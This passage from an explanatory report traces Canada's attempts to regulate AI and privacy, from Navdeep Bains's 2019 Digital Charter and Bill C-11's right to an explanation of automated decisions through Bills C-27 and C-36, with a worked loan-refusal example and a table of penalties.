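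That task could include both ethics and economics, but within a year one of the council's working groups was asking the government to help turn research into products. In a later article for Innovating Canada, the government likewise described the council's role as advising on Canada's strengths and global leadership in AI and finding opportunities for economic growth.

### Jobs and the more serious risks

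When Bains talked about technology and work, he emphasised opportunity. In February 2018 The Hill Times (2018), an Ottawa political newspaper, summed up his message in a headline about investments to help Canadians "seize opportunities created by technology". But a year later, an opinion article in the same newspaper, *What happens to people in the age of AI?* (2019), predicted that automation would eliminate or significantly change half of all Canadian jobs within a decade. That figure includes jobs that would change but not disappear, so it isn't a forecast of unemployment. Even so, Bains and Brison did not mention job losses in their article.

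They did not mention facial recognition, autonomous weapons or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe either, and searches of news coverage and government announcements found no comments from Bains on those subjects. CP24 reported that when he became Ontario Liberal leader in November 2026, he promised to unite the party and prepare it for the next election. The coverage searched contains no statement on AI from his campaign.

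### Trust as a route to adoption

Critics could argue that Bains and his colleagues talked about trust mainly because people who trust AI are more willing to use it. Their language supports this reading. The article says the Montreal conference would focus on "the responsible adoption of AI" and ends by presenting clear values and ethics as a way to "fortify Canada's global leadership". Researchers writing in The Conversation similarly concluded that AI's risks and harms had been marginal in Canada's national strategy.

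Bains also heard mostly from industry when he led discussions across the country on digital and data policy in 2018. Records obtained by the BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association show that over 65% of participants came from industry, 19% from universities and 9% from civil society. The Silicon Valley session included no civil society groups. The association used these numbers to question the article's claim of extensive consultation, but the ministers made that claim right after describing the impact questionnaire, a separate project, so the numbers are better evidence of whom Bains was hearing from.

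Rules can encourage AI adoption while also restraining it. A department that wants to automate a high-impact decision has to publish an assessment, find an expert reviewer and keep a human in charge, whatever the government's motive for requiring this. People also have good reason to distrust a system that offers no explanation or appeal, so earning their trust requires fixing those faults.

That reply works less well for Bains than for the directive, which came from another ministry and applied only to government. In his own area, the G7 statement, the conference and the council produced advice and shared principles, and companies could use AI much as before.

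## The 2019 Digital Charter and Bill C-11

Bains eventually proposed binding rules for companies, but Parliament never passed them. He set out his aims in the Digital Charter in May 2019 and introduced Bill C-11 eighteen months later. The bill would have replaced most of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the 2000 law on how businesses handle personal information. It would also have let people ask a company to explain a decision that an automated system had made about them.

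### The Empire Club speech

Bains launched the Charter on 21 May 2019 at the Empire Club of Canada, a speakers' forum in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *Minister Navdeep Bains reveals federal government’s Digital Charter*, he said that innovation could not happen at the expense of privacy and security, and that Canada would reach its "full innovative potential" only on a foundation of trust. In the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces Canada’s Digital Charter* (2019), he said that Canadians' trust in the digital world was "shaken" and that the country's competitiveness would depend on its use of data.

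The figures Bains used don't show that people share more data with companies they trust, though that is plausible. He said that 90% of the world's data was only a couple of years old and that five of the six most valuable listed companies dealt in data. But by his own account, trust was falling while those companies grew enormous. His argument works better as a prediction that distrust will eventually slow innovation than as a description of what had already happened.

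Three of the Charter's ten principles dealt mainly with how companies handle data: people's control over their data and consent to its use; transparency and the ability to move data between services; and strong enforcement. The other seven were internet access for everyone, safety online, modern digital government, fair competition, the use of data for good, the protection of democracy, and freedom from hate and violent extremism. None of the principles' headings mentions AI. Control and consent are relevant to AI because many AI systems learn from personal data, and transparency is relevant because people often can't tell how a system reached its result. The principles on data for good and enforcement could also apply to AI.

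The Charter was not legally binding. *Bill C-11* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2020), the Library of Parliament's summary of the later bill, describes it as principles that the government would take into account when developing policies and laws. Bains promised fines set as a percentage of a company's revenue, but these required legislation. On the day of the speech, he published proposals to reform PIPEDA, which were meant to give people "meaningful control without creating undue restrictions for business".

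The charter could easily be read as an election platform. The speech came five months before the October 2019 federal election, and few voters would oppose strong democracy or using data for good. Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, told BetaKit that the group's members were pleased with the government's concern but that "more work is needed" to make data serve Canada's economy.

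Bill C-11 followed the Digital Charter. It dealt with consent, transparency and enforcement, the principles closest to Bains's own responsibilities, and left out subjects such as online hate and elections. Part of the Charter was therefore a real legislative plan, though it may well have been useful in the campaign too.

### What the bill required of automated systems

Bains introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. Its main part was a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act, to which the section numbers below refer. The privacy commissioner and a House of Commons committee had called for reform. The European Union was also due to reassess by 2022 whether Canadian law protected personal data well enough for European companies to keep sending it to Canada without extra guarantees.

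Section 2 defined an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It listed techniques ranging from fixed rules and regression analysis to machine learning and neural networks. Lenders used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity depends on others, for credit scores long before the recent advances in AI. As with the directive for federal departments, a system could fall under the rules even if an employee made the final decision.

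Section 62 would have required companies to publish a general account of how they used these systems, but only for predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a significant impact on people. A bank would have had to disclose that it used software to help assess loan applications, but this general account would not have included its reasons for turning down a particular applicant.

That was the purpose of section 63, which applied when an individual made a request. The company had to explain the prediction, recommendation or decision and say how it had obtained the personal information behind it. According to Charland and colleagues, the impact did not have to be significant. In principle, a subscriber to a video service could have asked why it had recommended a particular film.

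In National Magazine's *A new privacy bill for our age*, the lawyer Carole Piovesan said that the bill's rules on automated decisions appeared to go further than those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's rules cover decisions made "solely" by automated systems. Requiring an explanation of every prediction about a person "could be really broad", she said. However, the GDPR gives people stronger rights over the decisions it covers, since they can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

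### The commissioner and the tribunal

Under PIPEDA, the privacy commissioner could investigate a complaint and recommend changes, but companies did not have to follow the recommendations. The complainant could then go to the Federal Court. The maximum fine for an offence was C$100,000.

Section 92 of the new act would have let the commissioner order a company to comply with the law or stop breaking it. For certain breaches, section 93 would also have let the commissioner recommend a financial penalty, but only a new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal could have imposed one, under section 94. The tribunal would have had three to six members, at least one with experience in information and privacy law. Companies could also have appealed to it against the commissioner's orders.

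The tribunal could not impose a penalty if a company showed that it had taken proper care to prevent the breach. The commissioner could not recommend one if the company had been following an approved certification programme that covered the point in question.

Charland and colleagues list the sections whose breach could lead the commissioner to recommend a penalty, and sections 62 and 63 are not among them. This weakened the AI provisions, because a company that refused to explain an automated decision would not have faced a recommended penalty for the refusal itself. The commissioner would first have had to order the company to give the explanation. Disobeying that order was an offence under section 125, for which a court could impose a fine after a prosecution.

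### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant writes to ask why. The lender has 30 days to answer in plain language, and can take up to 30 more if it gives notice. It might reply that the model predicted a high risk of default, mainly because of two missed credit card payments, and that the payment records came from a credit bureau.

If the applicant proved that one of those records was wrong, section 71 required the lender to correct it. But the bill did not require the lender to run the model again with the corrected record, and it gave the applicant no right to contest the decision or have a person review it. If the records were accurate but the model gave them too much weight, the explanation would have revealed the problem without giving the applicant a way to fix it.

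The bill also did not specify how detailed an explanation had to be. Section 70 let companies withhold personal information if disclosing it would reveal confidential commercial information, and a lender might have tried to use this exception to protect its scoring method.

If the lender had C$2 billion in global revenue, it would have faced these maximum amounts:

| Sanction | Who could impose it | Limit (whichever is higher) | Maximum for this lender |
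|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty | The tribunal | C$10 million or 3% of revenue | C$60 million |
| Fine, less serious procedure | A court | C$20 million or 4% of revenue | C$80 million |
| Fine, more serious procedure | A court | C$25 million or 5% of revenue | C$100 million |

The C$60 million penalty was for breaches such as collecting more information than necessary or failing to protect it. Ignoring the applicant's request could have led to the C$100 million fine only if the lender also defied the commissioner's order and the authorities prosecuted it. For a lender with C$100 million in revenue, the fixed amounts would have been higher, making its maximum penalty a tenth of its revenue and its maximum fine a quarter.

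Section 106 also allowed the applicant to sue for damages, but only after the commissioner or the tribunal had found that the lender broke the law, or a court had fined it for doing so.

### Objections, and the case for flexible rules

Therrien, the privacy commissioner, criticised the bill two days after Bains introduced it. He said it "opens the door to new commercial uses of personal information without consent" and did not make those uses conditional on respect for privacy rights. He also objected that its statement of purpose gave equal weight to privacy and companies' commercial interests. He later called the bill "a step back overall".

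Digital rights groups also criticised the bill. According to The Logic's *Ottawa takes second shot at overhauling Canada’s consumer privacy laws*, the disputed points included the exceptions to consent for businesses and the rules for de-identified data, which is information that a company has altered so that it no longer identifies anyone.

Section 18 let companies collect or use personal information without consent for certain business activities. These included any activity where getting consent would be impracticable because the company had no direct relationship with the person, which could have suited AI developers that get their data from other firms. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and the company could not use the information to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

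Section 21 would have let companies use de-identified data for internal research and development, again without consent. A lender, for example, could have used its past customers' records to develop a new model. Critics had reason to worry, because people can sometimes be identified by combining such data with other sources. The bill prohibited identifying people this way, and a company that did so would have risked the same fine of up to 5% of revenue.

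Another gap was political parties' handling of personal data. When an MP raised this in the Commons, the Liberal Gary Anandasangaree replied that the concern was valid but that Elections Canada was best equipped to deal with it, according to the parliamentary record republished on openparliament.ca (2020).

Bains made the government's case for the bill when debate opened on 24 November 2020. According to the House of Commons transcript, he said that the pandemic had moved more of people's activities online and that they wanted to know their information would be safe. Another supporter of the bill told MPs that stakeholders wanted "flexibility to innovate responsibly" and rules consistent with those of other jurisdictions. The Logic's *Ottawa’s big privacy overhaul offers new data rights for consumers* likewise described the bill as combining new rights for users with more flexibility for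 companies.

This argument has some merit. Asking for consent to every routine use of data produces long notices that few people read, and it can delay harmless research. Rules that name broad purposes may also last longer than rules written for one technology.

Therrien's verdict seems too harsh if one considers only automated decisions. PIPEDA contained no specific right to have them explained, and the commissioner could not issue binding orders under it. Therrien himself said that the bill essentially repeated PIPEDA's existing purpose, so the equal weight given to commercial interests was not new. His stronger argument was about the exceptions to consent. Whether the bill was a step back overall depends on how much privacy people would have lost through these exceptions, compared with what they would have gained from the new rights and the threat of large fines.

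The need for flexibility also doesn't explain why Bill C-11 gave people no right to contest a decision. The bill could have given companies more freedom to develop models and still required them to reconsider a refusal when an applicant challenged it.

### How the bill died

Bill C-11 never got past second reading, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's general principles and vote on whether to send it to a committee. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020* (2020) lists three days of debate, on 24 November 2020, 26 March 2021 and 19 April 2021. The bill was still at second reading on 15 August 2021, when Trudeau's election call ended the session and all unfinished bills died.

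Kearney, Manji-Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Where Things Stand*, reported that every opposition party had signalled support for the general scope of Bill C-11 and that the bill would probably reach committee.

Bill C-11 received only one day of debate while Bains was minister and two after Champagne replaced him. Bains's departure from cabinet in January 2021 may have slowed the bill, since the next debate came more than ten weeks later. But the government largely decides when the Commons debates its bills, so privacy reform was apparently not a high priority under either minister, perhaps because of the pandemic.

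### The second attempt, with an AI act

The government tried again in June 2022 with Bill C-27, which kept the right to an explanation, the tribunal and the maximum penalties. The government also tried to address criticism of C-11's rules on consent and de-identified data, The Logic reported.

The main addition was a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Bill C-11 had dealt with AI only where a company used personal information to make decisions about people. The new act would have regulated AI systems themselves and required companies to reduce the risks from "high-impact" ones. According to the summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), it would also have prohibited developers from using illegally obtained personal information to build AI, and anyone from making a system available if its use caused serious harm. The minister could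 have ordered companies to hand over records about their systems.

Bill C-27 got further than its predecessor. It passed second reading on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), and went to committee. It died in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session. The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that this left Canada without a broad federal law on AI and delayed PIPEDA reform for a second time.

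### The 2026 privacy bill

A third attempt, Bill C-36, is now before Parliament. Solomon, the AI minister, introduced it on 15 June 2026, eleven days after the new national AI strategy came out. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the government had signalled in that strategy that it would deal with AI's risks through targeted legislation. The bill contains no separate AI act.

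The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) keeps C-11's approach to automated decisions. Its definition of an automated decision system is nearly identical, except that it ends with "or other technique" so that newer methods clearly count. The law firm Gowling WLG confirms that the bill has provisions on automated decision-making. Sections 62 and 63 again deal with a company's openness about its practices and people's access to information, so C-11's general account and explanation on request have most likely survived.

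The three bills differ more in who would enforce them:

| | C-11 (2020) | C-27 (2022) | C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI act | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator | Privacy commissioner | Privacy commissioner | New digital commission |
| Separate privacy tribunal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty (the higher of) | C$10 million or 3% of revenue | C$10 million or 3% of revenue | C$10 million or 3% of revenue |

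C-36 partly addresses Therrien's complaint about C-11's purpose. Section 5 now recognises a "fundamental right of privacy" but still lists it alongside companies' need to use personal information.

The new regulator has become the most contentious part of the bill. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains that it would take over private-sector privacy from the privacy commissioner and also enforce a proposed law on online safety. *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page by the digital rights group OpenMedia, objects that the regulator would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* reports that experts are divided. OpenMedia's concern seems reasonable, because a minister who wants AI companies to invest in Canada may not welcome a regulator that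 fines them.

As of late August, the official record of Bill C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), showed no second-reading debate. Rijo reported on 19 September that the bill's fate depended on the autumn session (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Unless Parliament passes the bill, PIPEDA remains the law, and it gives applicants no specific right to an explanation when a model refuses them a loan.
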